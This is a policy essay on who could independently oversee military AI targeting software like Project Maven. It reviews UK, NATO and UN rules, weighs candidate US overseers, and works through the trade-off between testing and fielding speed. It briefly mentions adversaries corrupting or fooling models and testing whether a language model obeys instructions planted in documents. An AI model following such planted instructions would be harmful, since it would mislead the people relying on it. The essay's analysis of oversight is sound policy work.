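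The people who check the UK Ministry of Defence's AI are not independent of it. Every main organisation in the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and all of them had done so by 2025, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* (2025). The organisation's head and the officials responsible for delivering and operating its systems help choose the officer. Each organisation's board sends the second permanent under-secretary an annual statement of assurance, which must be backed by auditable evidence. Large or risky projects "should" have a means of independent ethics assurance, but this is a recommendation. A separate team verifies the model's performance, which is a useful check on the developers, but the team can belong to the ministry that wants to field the model. No outside body has a right to the data or the power to stop a system.

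The ministry also describes much of the policy as a goal. Programmes may tailor requirements they cannot meet if they assess and manage the added risk. The detailed risk-assessment toolkit in Part 2 was not public in 2025, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page from a project with the ministry's research laboratory. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how the ministry would rate a particular targeting tool.

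### NATO, China and Israel

NATO's members agreed on six principles for military AI in 2021. They closely match the Pentagon's ethical principles on defined uses, testing and deactivation. They apply to both decision support and weapons, which matters because NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025. But they are political commitments that each member applies in its own way, and they set no thresholds. In 2024 the Ministry of Defence reported that a NATO review board was developing a certification standard. If that standard required test results for each use, it could give smaller allies evidence that they cannot produce themselves.

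NATO could check a model's errors during the assessment phase that already ends its targeting cycle. In this phase, staff establish whether an attack had the desired effect and whether more action is needed. They could also record whether the nominated object was what the software had identified it as.

China's 2022 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons described "unacceptable" systems as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Software that proposes a target to an officer has a human in the process by design, so it falls well outside this description. As a party to Additional Protocol I, China must still review new means and methods of warfare, but it publishes little about how it does so.

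Israel does not appear to have published a directive comparable to JSP 936. The Israeli military's public statements on Gaza describe what analysts must do before an attack, but not how the software must be tested or when it must be switched off.

### UN talks in late 2026

The main UN talks concern autonomous weapons and take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and landmines. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons (AFP, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, Geo News, 2026). Supporters of a treaty on these weapons hoped the convention's review conference in November would open formal negotiations.

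The convention works by consensus, and the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported or were open to such a treaty. The conference instead gave a group of government experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

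Even a binding agreement would probably not cover decision-support software. The draft under discussion in March 2026 covered systems that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention, according to ThePrint. Maven can identify targets and help select them, but a person orders the strike. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not cover target-nominating software for the same reason.

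The experts' drafts still contain ideas that would suit decision support. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), drafted in December 2025, includes timely deactivation and limits on where weapons operate among its measures for autonomous weapons. It also recommends legal reviews throughout a weapon's life, which resembles Kwik's proposal. Some participants objected that the draft only recommends reviews, testing and training, when it should require them, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. In a statement to the talks, Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out that Article 36 already makes weapons reviews a legal duty. That duty applies to parties to the protocol, so a binding text would add more for a country such as the United States, which has not ratified it. By contrast, Türkiye held that the draft's references to human control create no new legal standards,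 according to a United Nations transcript.

Discussions of military AI in general are less advanced. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle, and asked states for their views on uses other than autonomous weapons. At a Security Council debate on conflict and rapid technological change on 24 November 2026, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross said that no technology should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (ICRC, 2026).

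The international text that best covers decision support is a political declaration on military AI, which the United States launched outside the UN in 2023. It expressly includes decision-support systems, and its commitments on defined uses, testing and deactivation are much like NATO's. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The declaration is not legally binding and creates no body to check whether states comply.

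The European Union's AI Act excludes AI that armed forces use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company also sells its general-purpose model to civilians, the act applies to those sales. The documents it requires could help an overseer trace how the company built the model, but they would contain little evidence of how well the model ranks targets.

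## Who could be the independent overseer, and what would oversight cost in speed?

No international body has the right to inspect a targeting model, so the overseer of an American system would have to be an American institution. The table compares seven candidates on the four tests of independence (money, appointments, data and the power to stop fielding), and on their legal powers and technical staff.

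| Candidate | Legal powers | Money and appointments | Access to classified data | Technical staff | Can it stop fielding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's AI office | Sets AI policy for the department | The defence secretary controls both | Direct, since it runs Maven | Many AI specialists, few of them in responsible AI | Probably, but only by halting its own programme |
| Operational test office | Approves test plans, reports to the secretary and Congress | Pentagon budget; the president appoints the director | A legal right to test data, but little secure workspace | Experienced weapons testers, much reduced since 2025 | No, though major weapons need its report before full production |
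| Inspector general | Audits, investigates and subpoenas documents | The president appoints and can dismiss | Broad, but the secretary can block some inquiries | Mostly auditors and investigators | No |
| GAO | Audits for Congress and can demand records | Congress pays; the head has a 15-year term | Broad, except for some intelligence records | Auditors, with some scientists and engineers | No |
| Congressional committees | Draft laws and budgets, subpoena witnesses | Independent of the Pentagon | Members and cleared staff, often after negotiation | Very few | Only if Congress passes a law |
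| Civilian technical institute | None over the military at present | A civilian department | Only by agreement | Good on general-purpose models, weaker on targeting | No |
| Cleared outside laboratories | None beyond their contracts | The Pentagon pays | Whatever the contract allows | Strong | No |

### The Pentagon's AI office

The AI office knows more about Maven than any other candidate, but it runs the programme and so cannot oversee it independently. It also has few staff working on responsible AI, the Pentagon's term for making AI systems safe and trustworthy. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an account of GAO's October 2026 review, reports that the office had filled only three of its ten authorised responsible-AI posts in February 2026. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was being restructured.

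The department's main forum for coordinating this work, the Responsible AI Working Council, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, four parts of the department had problems that they said "would have benefited from collaboration." The council has resumed meeting, but no charter sets its duties or how often it must meet, and GAO warned that it could stop meeting again. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete.

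Officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, and that the true number was probably higher. At one working day per use, three people would need about six months to look at each one once. The department leaves most of this work to the armed services and agencies, so the three would not have to do it alone, but they would have little time to help with each use.

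In mid-2025, GAO asked ten services and agencies about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment. Four said no requirements for their system matched the department's principles for responsible AI. Ten hand-picked cases cannot show how common these gaps are. According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps said the responsible-AI tools were not available on classified networks, where most targeting work takes place.

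GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the staff shortage. The department agreed to both in an email, and GAO set no completion date. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the office from under the deputy secretary to under the research chief. *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) calls this "an effective demotion". Supporters expect the move to speed up delivery by putting research and deployment under one official, but the lower rank probably makes it harder for the office to refuse a request from a four-star commander.

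### The operational test office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) describes an office that is separate from the people who buy weapons, approves the test plans of every programme on its oversight list, and reports to the secretary of defense and Congress before a major weapon goes into full production. The director can also add smaller programmes to the list, and these could include software that nominates targets.

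The office has this influence only when there is a production decision to delay. A programme needs permission to build another 500 missiles, but it can copy a model to 500 computers in an afternoon. For software, the office's main powers are therefore to approve or reject the test plan and to report its findings to Congress.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 civilian posts, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The order set military staff at 15. Tables in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) show that authorised civilian posts had risen to 45 by January 2026, the latest public figure. The land-warfare team shrank from 19 posts to five, while the cyber team lost only one of its ten. The reorganisation also closed a directorate whose duties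 included emerging technologies.

The oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The watchdog group POGO gives totals of 251 and 152, a similar drop. Some programmes left because they had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, so the cuts do not explain every removal. By GAO's figures, the workload still rose from about two programmes per authorised civilian post before the cuts to nearly four afterwards. Staff told GAO that they now oversee weapons outside their expertise, and that this makes it more likely that troops will receive equipment with undocumented faults. Scanlon (2026) notes in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that GAO found a risk but no confirmed case.

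Hegseth's order also ended the office's contract support, including support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit laboratory that managed the Pentagon's raw test data. According to a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), staff had no central access to those data for roughly two months. They also lost some of the secure rooms where they can read classified material.

The office has the right legal purpose but fails the funding test, because a single memorandum removed most of its staff. Congress has since required the secretary to request a budget large enough for the director's duties. The administration later asked to cut that budget by two-thirds, which suggests that the requirement should specify a minimum amount.

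### Inspectors general, GAO and Congress

An inspector general investigates waste, abuse and mismanagement inside a department. The DoD Inspector General has already examined the AI office and found that its responsibilities were not clearly defined, partly because two key policy documents were still drafts in June 2024. The inspector general can see most records, but the defence secretary may stop an inquiry that touches on operational plans or intelligence, provided that Congress receives an explanation. An inquiry into a targeting model would touch on both. The post is also insecure, as President Trump showed in January 2025 when he dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others.

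GAO's funding and appointments are more independent than those of any body inside the Pentagon, since Congress pays for it and only Congress can remove its head. But it is slow and has little power to make the department act. The audit behind the October report took 25 months, long enough for a programme that adopted a new model every month to replace its model about 25 times. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations on weapons testing. GAO reports that the department agreed fully with seven, agreed partly with five and rejected one. By August 2026 the department had carried out none of them, according to Warren's letter. Some 2023 recommendations on the AI workforce also remain open.

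Only Congress can turn such recommendations into duties, but individual members have little power to compel an answer. In the August letter, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth 26 questions about the test office and gave him two weeks to respond. Both are Democrats and the senior minority members of their subcommittees (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*), so they cannot issue a subpoena without support from the majority. Even a demand from Congress as a whole can go unanswered for months. Lawmakers had directed the test office to report within 60 days on how the cuts affected its work, and it had not done so by May 2026.

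Congress is too slow to suspend a model soon after it starts to fail, but it can decide who may do so. It has changed Pentagon reporting lines before. The 2024 defence act made the head of the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, report directly to the defence secretary.

### Institutes, laboratories and a division of the work

A civilian institute would have no stake in Maven's success. The closest existing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department, which has tested general-purpose models, mostly under voluntary agreements with developers. It could test whether a language model follows instructions planted in a document, but it would need new staff, clearances and legal rights to judge a vision model on classified drone video. Its head would still answer to the same president as the defence secretary.

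Outside laboratories already employ many of the people oversight would need. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reports that the test office lost between 100 and 200 contract staff in the 2025 cuts. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's acquisition chief under President Biden, said these were people "you can't just grab off the street." But the order for the cuts gave them only about a week to stop work. A laboratory that the Pentagon can dismiss that quickly has a reason to be cautious in its reports.

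No candidate passes all four tests, so Congress would have to combine several of them or change one. The operational test office is probably the best base, because it already has a legal right to test data, experience of realistic trials and a duty to report to Congress. It would need five changes in law:

- explicit authority over software that nominates or ranks targets, whatever route the Pentagon uses to buy it
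- a minimum budget and a fixed term for the director
- its own live copy of nomination logs and strike findings
- multi-year contracts with laboratories, which only the director can end
- power to suspend a model or one of its uses, subject to a written override by the secretary that goes to Congress

GAO has already raised the questions of the office's authority over fast-track programmes and of a government-run store for test data. Under this arrangement, GAO would audit the overseer instead of the models, which suits its slower pace. The office would still sit inside the Pentagon, and a determined secretary could override it repeatedly. A new agency outside the department would be more independent, but it might take years to hire staff and get them security clearances, and American forces are already using these models.

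The overseer should also be selective about which systems it tests. In *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, from Air & Space Forces Magazine, Josh Wallin of CNAS worries about "getting bogged down in process" if the Pentagon treats a personnel system like a weapon. Most of the 378 reported uses may not need an outside tester.

### The case for less oversight

Hegseth put the argument for speed bluntly in a November 2025 speech that Scanlon quotes: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A new system may have faults, but troops who wait for a perfect one have to fight with what they already have. If testing means that troops find missile launchers a month later, the people those missiles kill during that month die because of the delay, though no accident report will list them.

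China will not pause while an American office reviews a test plan, and a force whose software is a year behind may lose aircraft or a battle. AI becomes outdated faster than other equipment. Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, said that a model needs regular updates during a conflict, because otherwise it will "go stale", the enemy will corrupt it, and it will be worse than having no AI. An overseer that takes three months to approve each update could leave analysts with a model that the enemy has already learned to fool.

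Hegseth's order called parts of the test office's work "redundant" because the armed services have their own testers. The Pentagon said the cuts would give the services and combatant commands "greater trust". On this view, commanders already answer for every strike, have military lawyers to advise them and can face a court martial, and a civilian who bears none of that responsibility should not decide which tools they may use. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary who values the test office, conceded that it is "burdensome" and that scaling it back "might make some sense" after years of growth.

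People who hold this view can also point to human error. Analysts, not software, probably left the school in Minab on the target list, and no independent office measures how often a tired analyst mistakes a tractor for a launcher. It seems inconsistent to hold back a model for its mistakes if the analysts it would help make more.

Finally, every outsider with access is another person who could leak, lose or sell a secret. A good test report is especially sensitive because it lists the conditions in which the model fails. On 30 July 2026, the Pentagon removed the links to 25 years of the test office's annual reports for a similar reason, calling the step "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture."

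### How much delay has independent testing caused?

The best count of disputes comes from GAO's 2015 study. The test office oversaw 454 programmes between fiscal years 2010 and 2014, and GAO asked the armed services which of them had had significant disputes with the office. They named 42, or about 9 percent. GAO then examined ten of the most serious disputes and found that only three had considerable effects on cost or schedule. Disputes over a destroyer and the F-35 fighter added hundreds of millions of dollars, and a dispute over an aircraft carrier was still unresolved. GAO found that the office had raised valid concerns in all ten cases, but service officials thought some of the tests it wanted went beyond what was necessary.

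The services had good reason to name the programmes that annoyed them, so the 42 are unlikely to leave out many major disputes. But the study counted disputes, not the time that testing ordinarily takes, so it would not include a programme that spent six months on a test without complaint. GAO also cites an assessment that the Pentagon's acquisition chief commissioned in 2011 after complaints about testers. The assessment found no significant evidence that testers typically add unplanned requirements, cost or delay.

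The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) is more critical of how the Pentagon tests. Contractors, developers and operational testers often work one after another, each handing results to the next. Government teams may not be ready for a shared test, or a test range's schedule may change. The board says the resulting inefficiency slows the purchase of new weapons. The final operational tests may also come years after the military wrote its requirements, by which time the enemy has changed.

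The board found that compressed schedules on fast-track programmes caused delays later, when engineers discovered faults while joining the parts together. It did not conclude that programmes should test less. Recent hypersonic missile programmes replaced gradual tests of components with full-scale tests of complete missiles, and most of those tests failed. Skipping a test can therefore save no time, because the programme has to find and repair the fault later, at greater expense.

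The board's most encouraging example is Kessel Run, an Air Force team that writes software for air operations centres. Independent testers work inside the team during development, and the operational test office oversees the programme. Kessel Run still delivers a new version about once a week on average, and new code is in use about eight hours after developers commit it, so outside oversight does not have to cause long delays.

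Targeting is a harder case because a strike on the wrong house cannot be undone. Kessel Run's work on this schedule is not safety-critical, and the team routinely accepts the risk of releasing software before formal tests are complete. If a user reports a faulty menu, the team can correct it the next day. These figures are evidence that testers can keep up with frequent releases, but not that they can measure a rare and deadly error in a week.

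### Replies to the case for speed

The board's findings support testing in parallel with development. If independent testers join a programme at the start, they can film vehicles and prepare scoring software while the developers are still training the model, then run the tests as soon as it is ready. GAO found in December 2025 that the Pentagon's policies for its main weapons programmes largely failed to reflect the practice of involving testers early. Shanahan also suggests training people in combat units to test updates on the spot, since a model may need a new version within hours. An overseer could accept this for small updates if it supplied the test images and received the results, though a tester in the unit would still be under pressure from the commander who wants the update.

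Untested tools may also save less time than their advocates expect. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and then bypass it. In Wallin's example from air combat, a DARPA program beat a human pilot in a simulator, but when engineers put it in a real aircraft, the safety pilots kept switching it off because of the novel behaviour that had looked impressive in simulation. Spending a few days with those pilots at the start might have saved months.

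Kane and Chaudhry think the side that uses a model most widely gains the advantage, whereas the argument from rivalry assumes that the side that fields it first does. They say wide use requires trust, training and test capacity. They also point out that the Pentagon missed its own July 2026 deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects. The reason is not public, but the department had already given a board the power to waive its testing rules, so removing rules was evidently not enough. Shanahan wants faster updates but calls it "risky" to rush systems into the field for fear of losing to China.

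Commanders would remain responsible for strikes under an independent overseer. They can answer for their judgment only if they know how reliable their tools are, and a commander in the field cannot measure a model's false-positive rate in snow. Courts martial also take place after the event, and they deal with individual misconduct rather than a software fault shared by a hundred units.

The claim that a model makes fewer mistakes than people is a good reason to measure both error rates. If a model makes a third as many mistakes as unaided analysts, an independent trial would show it, and the programme could use the result to persuade sceptical commanders and allies. Without such a trial, the only support for the claim is the word of the model's builders.

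Secrecy is a reason to choose the overseer's staff carefully, but a weak argument against having an overseer. More than 100,000 people already use Maven, so 50 cleared testers would increase the number with access by about 0.05 percent. That figure slightly understates the risk, because a tester knows the model's weaknesses and most users do not. The force can limit this risk by keeping the complete list of weaknesses in a few secure rooms, which makes the test office's loss of such rooms hard to justify as a saving.

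The law requires the test office to give Congress an unclassified version of its annual report, and the director can leave out anything that would help an enemy. Removing old reports protects few secrets, because anyone could have downloaded them for years. POGO found that the files were still on the same website in mid-August, with no links to them, and has published its own copies.

When a danger is urgent, a waiver can let a force use a model before the tests are finished. It should cover one use in one theatre, require extra checks by analysts and expire after perhaps 30 days unless the overseer has seen new results. The Pentagon has an urgent route for buying weapons that limits a programme to two years, but that is far too long for a model that changes every month. An expiry date means that officials have to act to keep an untested model in use, so the waiver can't continue just because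 everyone has forgotten about it.

### What would decide between the two sides?

The disagreement is partly about values, such as how much risk to foreign civilians a force should accept to protect its own soldiers. But much of it depends on measurable facts. Suppose a unit approves 1,000 targets a month. At the error rates in the invented trial described earlier, about 280 of these would be wrong without the model, and about 100 with the model and a two-minute review. If the model works equally well in a new theatre, each month of delay causes about 180 more wrong approvals.

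Now suppose that the model fails in that theatre, that 60 percent of approvals are then wrong, and that nobody notices for three months. Fielding the model without an independent test would cause 960 more wrong approvals than leaving the analysts to work alone. If a reliable test takes one month, testing first is the better choice unless the chance that the model works is above 84 percent:

180 × chance it works = 960 × chance it fails

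The answer depends on how fast the test and the monitoring are. If the test took three months, the unit should field the model first whenever the chance that it works is above 64 percent. If the test took one month but good monitoring would expose a failure within two weeks, the threshold would be 47 percent. Early detection makes it safer to start sooner, so people who want faster fielding have a strong reason to support an overseer with live access to nominations and strike findings.

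Nobody has published the chance that a targeting model which passes its own programme's tests will also pass an independent one. The Pentagon could estimate it by having independent testers assess 20 models already in use, which would delay nothing. If all 20 passed, it could be 95 percent confident that at least 86 percent of similar models would pass, which on these numbers would justify fielding models before testing them independently. If five failed, testing first would be better by the same calculation.
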